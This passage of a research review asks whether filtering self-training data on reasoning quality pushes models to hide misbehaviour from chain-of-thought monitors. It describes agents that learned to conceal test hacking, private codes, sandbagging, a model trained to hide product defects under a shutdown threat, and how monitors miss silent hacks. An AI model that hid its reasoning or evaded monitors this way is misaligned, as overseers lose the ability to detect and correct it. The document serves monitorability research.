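How long the agent trained against the monitor made a large difference. The researchers showed this by comparing the penalized agent with the baseline agent under rejection sampling, in which an agent repeats a task until the monitor accepts a run, up to a limit of 32 attempts. The monitor screened both agents' runs, but only the penalized agent had been trained against it.

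Early in training, the penalized agent produced more genuine solutions than the baseline agent with rejection sampling and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through training, the share of tasks on which the penalized agent submitted an accepted cheat began to rise quickly, while the baseline's share stayed low. Keeping that share low meant wasting attempts. By midway through training, the baseline often failed to produce a single acceptable run in 32 tries because it usually cheated and usually disclosed it.

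This comparison is the closest Baker and colleagues came to filtering runs, and it shows that a filter can limit cheating as long as the model doesn't learn from it. They filtered only the finished agent's runs and did not train a model on the accepted ones. Self-training adds that training step, and the comparison doesn't test whether it puts the same pressure on the reasoning as a reward would.

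To keep the early gains, developers would have to stop applying the penalty before the agent learns to hide its cheating. The researchers could identify that moment because they had built tasks with measurable cheating. Most tasks have no such measure, and the change may come at different times for different kinds of work. The researchers conclude that it may be safer to leave the chain of thought unrestricted and accept a somewhat less capable or more expensive model, a tradeoff they call a monitorability tax. OpenAI's summary strongly advises developers against heavy supervision of the reasoning in frontier models and recommends extreme caution even with light supervision.

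Leaving the reasoning unselected isn't safe by itself. The baseline agent cheated more than the other agent, but an overseer could see the cheating and fix the cause. If nobody reads the reasoning, or nobody repairs the tests, the developer has the more dishonest model with no compensating benefit.

### Open models and unseen tasks

OpenAI's experiment used a private model on private infrastructure, so outsiders could not check it directly. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, reproduces the effect on open models by rewarding them jointly for completing a task and satisfying a monitor, in two settings designed to encourage hacking. The first used Mostly Basic Programming Problems, a standard set of short exercises that a model can solve honestly. In the second, a problem called Largest Island, the model could earn the reward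 only by hacking. In both settings, models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to misbehave.

The exercises are more informative than Largest Island, where a model can earn the reward only by hacking. Training there can only teach the model to hack without being flagged by the monitor or to give up the reward. The exercises can be solved properly, so a model that hides its hacks there is stronger evidence that the pressure itself is dangerous. They also look more like self-training, where developers generally choose tasks that the model can solve at least some of the time.

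The same experiments weaken another part of the argument. The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect hacking. The probes still caught most of the hacks after the models had learned to deceive the text monitor, so an overseer who has lost the chain of thought may have another way to find them. Probes need access to the model's internals, though, and Baker and colleagues point out that activations differ from one model to the next, while a word means much the same in any model's reasoning. A developer can monitor a new model's text just by prompting an existing language model.

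Training against a detector of either kind carries risks, but it doesn't always fail. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) used a coding environment in which models naturally learn to hardcode test cases, and penalized them when a detector reading their activations found signs of deception. Some models learned to evade the detector, while others remained honest. Models could stay honest when the penalty was large enough and a second penalty kept them close to their starting point. Because the detector read activations, the result can't be applied directly to a judge of written reasoning, but it is evidence that training against a detector doesn't have to lead to concealment.

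Concealment would be less of a problem if it were confined to the tasks on which a developer penalized the reasoning. The developer could then distrust the reasoning on coding tasks, for example, and still rely on it elsewhere. Researchers tested whether concealment stays confined in this way in two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, using multiple-choice questions that contained leaked information. The leak might be a score from an incorrect grader, a user's mistaken belief, or a narrow set of tests that the wrong program passed. The prompt instructed the model to ignore the leak, but the reward favored using it. A second model penalized any chain of thought that revealed that the model had used the leak.

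The researchers trained the model on three of these four kinds of question at a time, mixed with 800 ordinary questions, and tested it on the fourth. They also tested it on medical questions in which a user held a dangerous false belief that the model could go along with. On the kinds used in training, the models hacked at nearly the maximum rate and the monitor flagged almost none of their reasoning. In the clearest cases, the models also kept hacking on both the held-out and the medical questions, and detection stayed near zero.

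Those cases were the best examples from four training runs, so they show what can happen more than how often it does. The effect was weaker when the researchers removed the markup around the leaked information. For the larger model, it appeared on held-out questions about code or leaked scores, but not on those about a user's mistaken belief. The questions were also simple enough for the models to hack without written reasoning, and the reward directly encouraged the hacks. Even with those limits, the result gives a developer reason to worry that a penalty applied only to code could also make reasoning less informative on other work.

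### Weak pressure in deployed models

Frontier developers have accidentally put pressure on the chain of thought, which provides some evidence about much weaker signals. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward in about 8% of training episodes. The same technical error affected two earlier models. The post argues that such mistakes reduce how much one can trust a model's reasoning. One of its authors guesses that Anthropic's models reason less openly than OpenAI's because their training, in effect, optimizes against the chain of thought, but he doesn't consider these accidents the main cause.

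Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes a similar mistake at OpenAI, where some of the models that graded runs for recent systems could see the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the runs. OpenAI found that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grades, and that its general measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant through the affected training. It also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant to check the effect on that measure and found none.

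The reviewer says this evidence removed about 80% of the concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models. He gives roughly a 3% chance that the training taught them to stop mentioning power-seeking goals or something similarly worrying. OpenAI's tests could miss this if, for example, a model mentioned such goals in one of every thousand affected runs and the grader marked down only those. Training might then remove the statements without changing the general score. Frontier training runs are so large that even this small fraction could amount to more training than most published experiments have used. OpenAI's own experiments did not find large changes, even though nearly all of them applied pressure to more samples than the released models had received. The reviewer accepts that for the properties OpenAI tested, but he warns that rare statements about bad intentions might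 respond differently.

A reasoning-quality filter probably falls between these cases and Baker and colleagues' use of a monitor in the reward. A grader that happens to see the reasoning may ignore it, whereas a filter keeps or discards runs based on their reasoning. The OpenAI accident is therefore only modestly reassuring for someone planning to filter on purpose.

### What Korbak and colleagues recommend

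Korbak and colleagues wrote the best-known statement of concern about such training choices. The 41 authors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, who wrote as individuals. They warn that rewarding a model for shorter reasoning, valid steps, a certain style or the absence of offensive content might make its reasoning a less faithful account of how it reaches decisions. Published data filters use similar criteria, so the warning covers more than penalties for confessing to a hack.

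They also list less direct pressures. Training the final answer to please a reward model can affect the reasoning, since the same parameters produce both. If people see the reasoning when they rate answers, their preferences about it can influence later training. Repairing the tasks that a monitor flags also puts a slight pressure on the reasoning, because it removes the hacks that are visible in the reasoning and leaves the others in place. Baker and colleagues raise the same possibility about their own repairs, although they had found no evidence of an effect. Leaving the reasoning unselected therefore removes only some of the pressure on it.

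Their advice to developers is milder than OpenAI's. They ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train and whether to deploy a model. If monitorability declines during training, a developer might return to an earlier version. But they say a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability if supervising the reasoning greatly improved the model's alignment.

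The paper by Korbak and colleagues doesn't support a rule against ever selecting on reasoning. They say nobody yet knows which kinds of pressure, or how much of each, a model can undergo without serious harm to its monitorability. They also warn that firm commitments to preserve today's chain of thought could hinder better safety methods, and they present monitoring as an addition to other safety research. A clean chain of thought is weak evidence of good behavior when the model could have done its harmful reasoning internally.

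Baker and colleagues discuss an older argument for supervising a model's reasoning. Earlier research found that supervising each step helped the model reach correct answers for the right reasons, and Ought, a research organization, described the approach as safe by construction. Baker and colleagues think their results complicate this view, and they suggest supervising only part of the chain of thought as a possible compromise.

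### How far this applies to filtering training data

The experiments that produced obfuscated reasoning all put a monitor or detector into a reinforcement-learning reward, and none filtered a fine-tuning set for general reasoning quality. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this gap, writing of supervised fine-tuning on chains of thought that "it is unclear the effect these have on downstream monitorability." They add that fine-tuning could introduce less monitorable reasoning, which reinforcement learning could then strengthen.

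The argument applies most directly to a filter for stated bad intent, which removes the same kind of runs that Baker and colleagues' monitor penalized. Using the judge to select data rather than to set the reward may still be harmful, especially if the developer repeats the process over many rounds.

A filter for readability gives a model no direct reason to hide a hack, but it may teach the model to make its reasoning look tidy and leave out the false starts and awkward admissions that help a monitor. A commenter on Redwood Research's review suggested that fine-tuning in general could teach a model to make its reasoning look nice when it would otherwise have reasoned openly about misbehavior. The same commenter guessed that this matters little if the fine-tuning comes before reinforcement learning. Both claims are speculative, and a filter that removes only repeated sentences or sudden changes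 of language seems unlikely to do much harm.

A judge that reads the actions as well as the reasoning can also reject some silent hacks, which the monitor in the penalty experiment could not do. How easily the model can cheat matters at least as much as what the judge reads. Baker and colleagues left the tests editable, so their agent could easily cheat on every task. If a developer's tests are hard to trick, few silent hacks will pass the filter, and the model will have less misbehavior to learn to hide. The early part of training in Baker and colleagues' experiments brought only benefits, so a single round with a good gate might also stop well before concealment begins, though these experiments don't show when that happens in fine-tuning.

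Baker and colleagues also argue that overseers should care about what a model does, and that a bad thought doesn't matter unless it eventually affects an output. That is reasonable for a finished model, but self-training makes it harder to defend. Azarbal and colleagues found that training on suspicious reasoning could increase hacking even when every run in the training set ended in honest code. If the reasoning caused that increase, thoughts that did no harm in one model can lead the next to act harmfully, and leaving the reasoning unselected helps spread the problem even as it preserves the evidence of it.

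## The case for selecting only for reasoning that informs the reader

According to the middle position, the harm comes from what a developer selects for, not from selection itself. The developer would keep a hack that passed the tests if the reasoning disclosed it, and discard a hack described as an ordinary solution.

To act on this, a developer must be able to tell harmful from harmless selection before training starts, and needs a measure of informativeness that a model can't easily satisfy with empty text.

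### When pressure on the reasoning does harm

Experiments with optimization pressure on the chain of thought have had inconsistent results. Some models learned to obfuscate, while others kept reasoning openly despite an incentive to hide. Researchers have proposed an explanation that divides the reward in reinforcement learning into two parts. The output reward depends only on the final output, for example on whether the code passes its tests. The CoT reward depends only on the text of the reasoning, for example on whether a monitor objects to it. To earn the output reward, the model has to do the work that leads to the right output, so this reward shapes the computation behind the reasoning. The CoT reward acts on the words. The two can relate in three ways:

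- In conflict. Text that earns a high CoT reward cannot describe the computation that earns a high output reward. Baker and colleagues' penalized agent was in this position, since it passed tests by cheating and lost its reward if it wrote about cheating.
- Orthogonal. Some text both earns a high CoT reward and accurately describes the computation. If a developer rewards a model for reasoning in capital letters, it can still announce in capital letters that it is going to hack the tests.
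- Aligned. Text that earns a high CoT reward makes the model do computation that also improves its output. If a developer rewards sound derivations and penalizes flawed steps, the model has to work through the problem properly to write the text, and its answers improve.

The framework assumes that models start out transparent, because they reason in human language and tend to write down the critical steps of a hard problem. It mainly concerns tasks that the model needs written reasoning to do.

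The researchers classified several pairs of rewards in advance as in conflict, orthogonal or aligned, then trained models on them in two settings. In a coding task with a backdoor, a deliberately planted weakness, the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. In a task where the model tracked a sequence of coin flips to work out the final state, the monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. In both settings, monitorability fell sharply under the conflicting rewards and stayed high under the orthogonal and aligned ones. The framework also predicts that aligned rewards improve monitorability, but the results support this less strongly because they show only that monitorability didn't drop.

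The conflicting rewards were much harder to optimize. The researchers think this helps explain why some earlier experiments found no obfuscation, because a model that normally reasons transparently stops doing so only under strong pressure.

One of the conflicting rewards in the coin task was a length penalty, which sounds neutral. The model had to track the flips, and under the penalty it used abbreviations that a reader could no longer interpret with confidence. The same penalty might do no harm on a task where the model had been padding its reasoning. A developer therefore can't classify a criterion without considering the task and what can pass the tests.

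### Sorting the five kinds of quality

The researchers tested rewards, not data filters, so how their framework applies to the five meanings of "quality" is inferred rather than measured. The test gate takes the place of the output reward, and the filter that of the CoT reward. The table covers two runs that pass the tests by the same trick, one that states the trick and one that describes an ordinary solution.

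| Criterion | Run that states the trick | Run that describes an ordinary solution | Likely relation to the test gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | Kept | Kept | Orthogonal |
| Logical validity | Kept if the judge asks only whether each step follows | Kept unless the judge compares it with the code | Aligned if the model can solve the problem honestly |
| Agreement with the code | Kept | Removed if the judge understands the code | Orthogonal |
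| No guesswork | Kept | Kept | In conflict if the model has to guess |
| No stated bad intent | Removed | Kept | In conflict if tricks pass the tests |

Selecting for readability is like the rule about capital letters, because a model can still describe a hack in clear prose. If the judge also prefers short or tidy text, the selection is closer to the length penalty.

Validity is the usual example of an aligned criterion, but whether it is aligned depends on the tests. If the model can pass them only by a trick, a strict judge will reject reasoning that honestly describes the trick, because the trick is not a valid solution to the problem. The reasoning most likely to be approved is then a sound derivation that the code does not follow.

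Agreement with the code is the only one of the five that removes the silent hack and keeps the verbalized one, so it comes closest to the middle position. Qwen3's filter is a narrow version of this check because it only looks for inconsistency between two pieces of text, the thinking and the summary. A judge that compared the reasoning with the code would also remove honest code that followed a plan to special-case. Even if that plan revealed the model's intent, it misled the reader about the code.

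The filter that removes guesswork does the most damage when the model is stuck. A model that changes lines until the tests pass can write that it was guessing or make up an explanation of the bug, and the filter removes only the reasoning that admits to guessing. Favoring questions on which several attempts agree, as the developers of Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 did, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the model wrote about its confidence.

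When the filter targets stated bad intent, the conflict disappears if no trick can pass the outcome check. Every remaining run then contains honest code, so a truthful account of it passes the filter. The framework therefore gives some support to filtering on intent after a nearly perfect outcome check, such as the one Azarbal and colleagues used, but counts against it when the tests are loose. Developers rarely know how many tricks their tests have missed.

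### Scoring reasoning by what it predicts

A judge that checks agreement can make mistakes, and a model can learn to exploit them. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, replace the judge with a calculation. Writing *X* for the prompt, *Z* for the chain of thought and *O* for the output, they reward a model for increasing the mutual information between *Z* and *O*:

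*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = E[log *p*(*O* | *X*, *Z*) − log *p*(*O* | *X*)]

Here E means the average over runs. The quantity, *I*(*Z*; *O*) for short, is how much the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output when the reader already knows the prompt. Suppose a model has two programs for a task, one general and one that special-cases the tests, and outputs each half of the time. If it writes the same paragraph before both, the reader still has only a 50% chance of guessing which program will follow, and the mutual information is zero. If the reader can always tell from the reasoning which program will follow, the mutual information is one bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

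To score a single run, the researchers sample a group of *n* runs on the same prompt. They then compare the probability of the run's output after its own reasoning with the average probability of that output after each chain of thought in the group:

log *p*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ᵢ) − log[(1/*n*) Σₖ *p*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ₖ)]

They divide the result by the length of the output so that long programs don't score higher. In a simplified example, a program has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the other three chains of thought in its group. The average is 0.3, so the score before division is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the program were equally likely after all four, the score would be zero, however well written the reasoning was.

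This calculation needs no monitor because the probabilities come from the model itself. Nobody has to label hacks or decide in advance which kinds of misbehavior to look for. A verbalized hack can score well because the reasoning makes the hack predictable. Training also gives the model no feedback from a particular monitor, which it could otherwise learn to evade.

Mutual information is necessary for monitorability but doesn't guarantee it. Let *Y* be the property an overseer wants to know, such as whether the code is a hack, and assume that the prompt and output settle it. The information then splits in two:

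*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) + *I*(*O*; *Z* | *Y*, *X*)

The term *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) measures how much the reasoning reveals about the property, and the other term measures what else it reveals about the output. The researchers prove that reading the reasoning can improve a perfect monitor's accuracy over reading the prompt alone by at most √(2*I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*)). Neither term can be negative, so if the total is zero, the monitor gains nothing. But a large total may consist entirely of irrelevant information. For example, the reasoning might reveal that the program will use recursion instead of a loop but give no clue about whether it will cheat. Even when the information is relevant, a monitor can't use it without being able to decode it.

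The assumption about *Y* matters for self-training. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may not apply when an overseer wants to know about the computation itself or about the model. For example, an overseer may want to know that the model planned to special-case, even if the plan never reached the code. Mutual information would probably count against such a plan because the plan predicts the wrong program, even though it may be the most revealing part of the run.

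### Keeping reasoning informative under pressure

The researchers added the score to the reward in three settings where a model could cheat. In the coding setting, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote short Python programs and saw two tests. A third, hidden test identified programs that worked only on the visible ones. In the mathematics setting, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. In the last setting, a related model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and earned its reward if the result compiled, even if it was trivial.

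When the reward combined the task with approval from a monitor, the coding model hacked less for about 400 steps, then learned to hide its hacks and resumed hacking. When the same reward also included mutual information, the model unlearned hacking during training. In mathematics, hacking never emerged. In Lean, adding mutual information substantially reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it. For coding and mathematics, the monitor ended up about as accurate as when the reward used true labels to favor reasoning that led the monitor to the right verdict.

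They also graded the final models on coverage and legibility, which Emmons and colleagues score from 0 to 4. Mutual information raised coverage from 1.67 to 2.60 for coding and from 0.97 to 2.47 for Lean, but only from 3.27 to 3.33 for mathematics. Legibility was above 3.9 in every case, even for the models whose reasoning left out most of what a reader needed.

### Repairing models that had lost it

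In a follow-up, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), the researchers used mutual information to repair models whose reasoning had already become less informative. They did this in a separate stage of training, with no task reward and no monitor. They also made two changes to the method. First, the reward stopped rising once a run was more informative than most of its group, so training concentrated on the less informative runs. Second, they penalized the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain of thought. This discourages the model from inventing a private code, because the words it already uses have to keep leading to roughly the same programs.

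| What damaged the reasoning | Model | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A penalty for long responses | GPT-OSS-120B | Score of 3.48 out of 4, down from 3.79 | 56% of the loss recovered |
| A reward for evading a monitor | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Monitor caught 1.4% of hacks | Monitor caught 37.4% of hacks |
| Documents about monitoring | GPT-OSS-120B | Monitor caught 39.5% of deceptive denials | Monitor caught 93.1% of deceptive denials |

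In the first case, the score combines coverage and legibility on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The repaired model kept 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered 42% of the loss on MMLU-Pro and 24% on AIME, so the abstract's claim that the method recovers "most or all" is generous for this model. An appendix gives a score of 3.47 for what appears to be the same repaired model on GPQA-Diamond, while a 56% recovery implies about 3.66. These figures may come from different grading runs, and the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

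The second case is the most relevant to code. The damaged model hacked in 86% of its attempts and solved 11% properly. After repair, it hacked in 27% and solved 49%. The monitor's false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%, but it still missed more than three of every five remaining hacks. When the researchers left out the penalty against private codes, the monitor caught more of the hacks, 54.5%, but it wrongly flagged 20% of the other runs, and the model solved only 21% of the problems.

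Much of the change in behavior came from the model writing different reasoning. When the researchers gave the damaged model the repaired model's chains of thought and had it write the code, it solved 47.6% of the problems, almost as many as the repaired model did, compared with 12.0% after its own reasoning. They call this replacement, meaning that the model switches to an honest approach it could already carry out. In revelation, the model keeps its strategy and discloses it. The higher detection rate suggests that some revelation happened too.

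In the third case, the researchers had fine-tuned a customer-support model on synthetic documents that taught it to conceal product defects. The documents then described a monitor and a threat to shut the model down if its reasoning revealed the concealment. The repair reduced explicit denials from 56% to 25% of runs in which a product had a defect.

The same training also made models more predictable when their reasoning was intact. The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on three benchmarks of harmful requests, asking monitors to predict from partial reasoning whether the response would be safe. One monitor's balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe responses equal weight, rose from 64% to 75% on one benchmark and by about five points on each of the other two. Unsafe responses became less common on two benchmarks and slightly more common on the third.

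The evidence that undamaged models came to depend more on their reasoning is weaker. The researchers looked for passages that changed the probability of the model's final answer. On GPQA-Diamond, the share of GPT-OSS-120B's chains of thought with at least one such passage rose from 41.9% to 45.5%, well within the statistical uncertainty. The chains of thought also grew from an average of 71 sentences to 115. Task accuracy barely changed, but a developer would pay for the extra text each time the model ran.

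### Fine-tuning on screened reasoning

Both mutual-information papers use reinforcement learning. The closest published experiment to filtering self-training data is in *Learning to Be Monitored*, where Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned each model on its own reasoning after screening it. They used Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Mistral Small 3.2-24B. They also added something to the tasks that might influence the answer: a missing piece of evidence, a suggested answer, a reason to underperform on purpose or an incentive to deceive.

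A copy of each model wrote reasoning and an answer, with private instructions to explain what role the addition played. Another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, then screened the responses on these points:

- Attribution. The reasoning distinguishes what the task supplied, what the addition supplied and what the model concluded. Agreeing with a suggested answer doesn't count as having relied on it.
- Consistency. The answer follows the decision stated in the reasoning.
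- Leakage. The reasoning doesn't mention the private instructions.
- Format. The reasoning and the answer are both complete and in the required form.

The screener made small edits to some responses, but it had to preserve the answer and the model's stated attitude to the addition, and it could not correct the arithmetic. Fu and colleagues kept wrong answers and let a model accept, reject or ignore the addition. They did not choose any training examples based on scores from the monitors that later evaluated the models. This follows the middle position closely, since a response could enter the training set even if the model stated in it that it was answering wrongly on purpose.

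Of 3,420 tasks, between 2,874 and 3,284 yielded a response for training, depending on the model. For Qwen3.5-4B, almost all the tasks with added evidence or suggested answers did, compared with 63 of the 256 deception tasks. A filter that does not explicitly select for behavior can still change the mix of behavior in the training set.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the screened responses without the private instructions. They tested it with three monitors on 12 tasks from MonitorBench, a collection of monitoring tests. The usual score gives a monitor credit for recognizing that an addition, such as a hint, influenced the result, even though the model might have reached the same result anyway. Suppose a model gives the target answer 80% of the time with a hint and 40% without it. At least half of its target answers with the hint are due to the hint. If the monitor reports the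 hint's influence in 60% of all target answers given with the hint, it may have caught all the answers the hint caused or as few as 20% of them. Fu and colleagues therefore report scores based on both the highest and the lowest possible detection rates.

Fine-tuning raised both scores for all nine combinations of model and monitor. The gains were 2 to 19 points out of 100 on the more generous score and 4 to 14 on the stricter one. Results varied by task. With Qwen3-32B as the monitor, Qwen3.5-9B gained 48 points on deception but lost 21 on a task with added factual evidence. It also lost 9 to 12 points on three of the four tasks that encouraged underperformance, which are among the tasks where an overseer would most want candor.

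In one selected example, Qwen3.5-9B had to choose the main selling point of an app that claimed to protect privacy but collected user data. Before training, it wrote that it refused to deceive users to gain downloads, then promoted the app's privacy anyway. After training, it gave the same deceptive answer, but in its reasoning, it connected the answer to the pressure for downloads and acknowledged that the claim was dishonest. The three monitors recognized the pressure's influence in 12 of 12 judgments, up from 1 of 12 before training.

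This is only indirect evidence for filtering code runs, because the experiment had no coding tasks and no test gate. The researchers compared the fine-tuned models with the original ones, not with models trained on unscreened responses, so the private instructions may have produced much of the gain. The scores also measure disclosure, not whether fine-tuning made the models worse at ordinary work.

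### Private codes and convincing explanations

A model might learn to write reasoning that only seems informative. The screening method is vulnerable to this because its judge assesses whether an explanation is clear and consistent, and a false explanation can be both. Fu and colleagues did not test whether their models still reasoned openly when told to conceal their reasoning or evade a monitor.

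Mutual information is harder to satisfy with plausible prose, since the text has to predict the model's actual output. But the text may do so in a way that only the model can interpret. In the earlier paper, Anwar and colleagues tried to produce this failure by rewarding a three-billion-parameter model for solving equations while convincing a monitor that it would get them wrong. They ran the training five times with mutual information in the reward. In one run, the model ended up reasoning openly instead of misleading the monitor. In three, it partly misled the monitor, sometimes by writing mistakes that it ignored when computing the answer. In the fifth, where the monitor allowed for missing steps, the model developed an extreme private code. This run had by far the highest mutual information, yet the monitor could interpret almost none of the reasoning. The model's accuracy collapsed,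 so the code was of little practical use, but a more capable model might develop such a code without losing accuracy.

The researchers suggest calculating the probabilities with another model, such as the monitor, because a code that model couldn't read wouldn't help it. They did not try this, and it would again give the model being trained a particular reader to exploit. The penalty in the follow-up paper discourages new codes without specifying a reader. Even so, Anwar and colleagues state that no training objective can guarantee that a model hasn't learned to look monitorable while keeping the ability to conceal its reasoning.

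The researchers looked for one warning sign by measuring CoT controllability, which is how well a model can change its chain of thought on instruction while still doing the task. After adjusting for length, they found that the compressed GPT-OSS-120B followed such instructions 6.1% of the time. After repair, it did so 6.0% or 7.0% of the time, depending on how far they let its outputs change. This small difference is reassuring about the repair, but the model followed such instructions only 3.2% of the time before compression.

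A simpler way to game the score is to copy the answer into the reasoning. When the researchers told GPT-OSS-120B that the evaluator would reward reasoning that made its answer predictable, the share of its chains of thought that contained the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%. But a judge found explicit attempts to game the score in only about 1% of runs. Copying helps little if the model would give the same answer after any of its chains of thought.

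Most of the models in these experiments have between 3 and 24 billion parameters. GPT-OSS-120B, used in two of the three repairs, is larger but still well short of the frontier. The researchers had also deliberately damaged the models they repaired, and they say it is not yet known whether the gains extend to failures that arise naturally in stronger agents.

Someone who favors a stricter filter could accept all of these results and still object to training on hacks, even when the reasoning is informative. In the mutual-information experiments, the models kept generating new runs and could move toward honest solutions. A developer who filters a fixed set of runs for informativeness would keep the verbalized hacks and train on them, so someone would still have to read those runs and repair the tests.

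## Whether selecting data presses on reasoning as rewarding it does

In the experiments that produced obfuscated reasoning, a monitor's verdict was part of the reward. A reasoning-quality filter instead chooses which finished runs a model will train on. The first step of fine-tuning on those runs is also a step of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for every kept run and 0 for every discarded one. After that step, the two methods differ in how far they move the model, and a developer's choices can shrink the difference.

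### A filter written as a reward

Reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward of the runs a model writes. Let *R*(*r*, *y*) be the reward for a run with reasoning *r* and code *y*. REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this kind, samples runs on a problem *x* and moves the model's parameters in the direction

E[*R*(*r*, *y*) ∇ log *p*(*r*, *y* | *x*)]

Here ∇ log *p*(*r*, *y* | *x*) is the direction that makes a run more likely, and E is the average over the model's own runs. If the reward is 0 for discarded runs, they contribute nothing, which leaves the average direction for the kept runs multiplied by the fraction kept. Fine-tuning on the kept runs raises the log-probability of their text, so it follows the same average direction and differs only in the length of the step.

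*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning this way, as a reward-weighted objective in which discarded runs have zero weight, and includes STaR among the methods that fit. The match with reinforcement learning is exact only while the model is still the one that wrote the runs. As fine-tuning continues, the model changes but the training set doesn't, whereas reinforcement learning would sample new runs.

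With a test gate, the reward *t*(*y*) is 1 if the code *y* passes and 0 if it fails, so it depends only on the code. A quality filter changes the reward to *t*(*y*) × *q*(*r*, *y*), where *q* is 1 if the judge approves and 0 otherwise. Baker and colleagues' penalized agent had a reward of the same form, since it had to pass the tests without the monitor flagging it.

### What repeated rounds converge on

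A judge may approve similar runs only some of the time, so let *a*(*r*, *y*) be the probability that a run survives the whole selection. Suppose also that the model fits its training set perfectly, writing each kind of run as often as it appears there. After one round, the probability of a run is its old probability times *a*, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Another round with the same judge multiplies by *a* again, so after *k* rounds

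*p*ₖ(*r*, *y*) ∝ *p*(*r*, *y*) × *a*(*r*, *y*)ᵏ

The symbol ∝ means "equal after rescaling", and the formula applies to each problem separately.

Under a test gate, *a* depends only on the code, so all runs with the same program gain or lose by the same factor. The mix of reasoning that accompanies a given program stays the same:

*p*ₖ(*r* | *y*) = *p*(*r* | *y*)

If the model admits to skipping the tests in four of every five runs that do so, it will still admit it in four of five after training. A quality filter gives a different result:

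*p*ₖ(*r* | *y*) ∝ *p*(*r* | *y*) × *a*(*r*, *y*)ᵏ

When a judge selects data on reasoning quality, the reasoning shifts toward what the judge approves of, even if the code stays the same. This is optimization pressure on the CoT, and it grows with every round. The result for the test gate is idealized, because a real model generalizes from one task to another and its reasoning can change even when training rewards only outputs.

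A similar result exists for image generators. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyzed a loop in which users choose their favorite of several images and the next model trains on the choices. When users choose from a very large number of images, *t* rounds have the same effect as reinforcement learning from human feedback with a weight of 1/*t* on the penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is therefore a tenth as strong after ten rounds as after one. If the reward is log *a*, their formula becomes the one above.

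Ferbach and colleagues also proved that if all the training data in the loop comes from these choices, the model eventually produces only the highest-scoring outputs the first model could produce. For a reasoning filter, those are the runs the judge is most likely to approve, whether or not their code is honest.

### An invented example

Suppose a model's passing runs fall into four groups, and a judge approves a different share of each. The figures below are invented, and the results are calculated from the formula. The last column shows the results if the developer skips the reasoning filter and improves the tests to reject 90% of all hacks.

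| Passing runs | At the start | Share the filter keeps | After one filtered round | After two filtered rounds | With better tests instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, clean reasoning | 60% | 90% | 82.8% | 90.3% | 73.2% |
| Honest, but musing about shortcuts | 20% | 30% | 9.2% | 3.3% | 24.4% |
| Verbalized hacks | 16% | 10% | 2.5% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| Silent hacks | 4% | 90% | 5.5% | 6.0% | 0.5% |
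| All hacks | 20% | | 8.0% | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Share of hacks that are verbalized | 80% | | 31% | 4.7% | 80% |

The filter cuts hacking by more than two thirds in two rounds. But in 1,000 runs, a monitor that catches every verbalized hack and no silent one would catch 160 of the 200 hacks at the start, 25 of 80 after one round and 3 of 63 after two, so the number it misses would rise from 40 to 60.

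The share of silent hacks grows because the judge can't distinguish them from clean, honest runs. The two groups stay at a ratio of 4 to 60, and both grow as the other groups shrink. With endless rounds, silent hacks would level off at 6.25%. In this idealized model, the filter removes verbalized hacks, and nothing turns them into silent ones.

Someone in favor of filtering could reasonably accept twenty more silent hacks per thousand runs in order to remove almost all of the 160 verbalized ones, especially if nobody was going to read the reasoning. The filter also removes most of the musing about shortcuts, which the perfect-labels experiment suggests can lead to later hacks. Better tests don't remove that musing, and its share rises because they remove the hacks around it.

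Better tests still leave far fewer hacks, and only about 0.5% of runs are silent hacks. A developer could also combine the two. After one round with both, 0.9% of runs are hacks, and 31% of those are verbalized. That is fewer hacks than with better tests alone, but slightly more silent ones, at 0.6% of runs.

The table assumes every problem has the same mix of runs, but hard problems probably have a worse one. In an invented example, 10% of the passing runs on a problem are honest and clean, 72% are verbalized hacks and 18% are silent hacks. After one round with the same filter, 28% are honest, 22% are verbalized hacks and 50% are silent hacks. Total hacking falls from 90% to 72%, but the share of silent hacks nearly triples.

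### How far one round can move a model

Some developers sample *N* runs for each problem and keep the one the judge scores highest. A known bound limits how much this changes the model. The measure is Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of the logarithm of how much more likely the selected runs have become. For best-of-*N* selection it is at most

log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*

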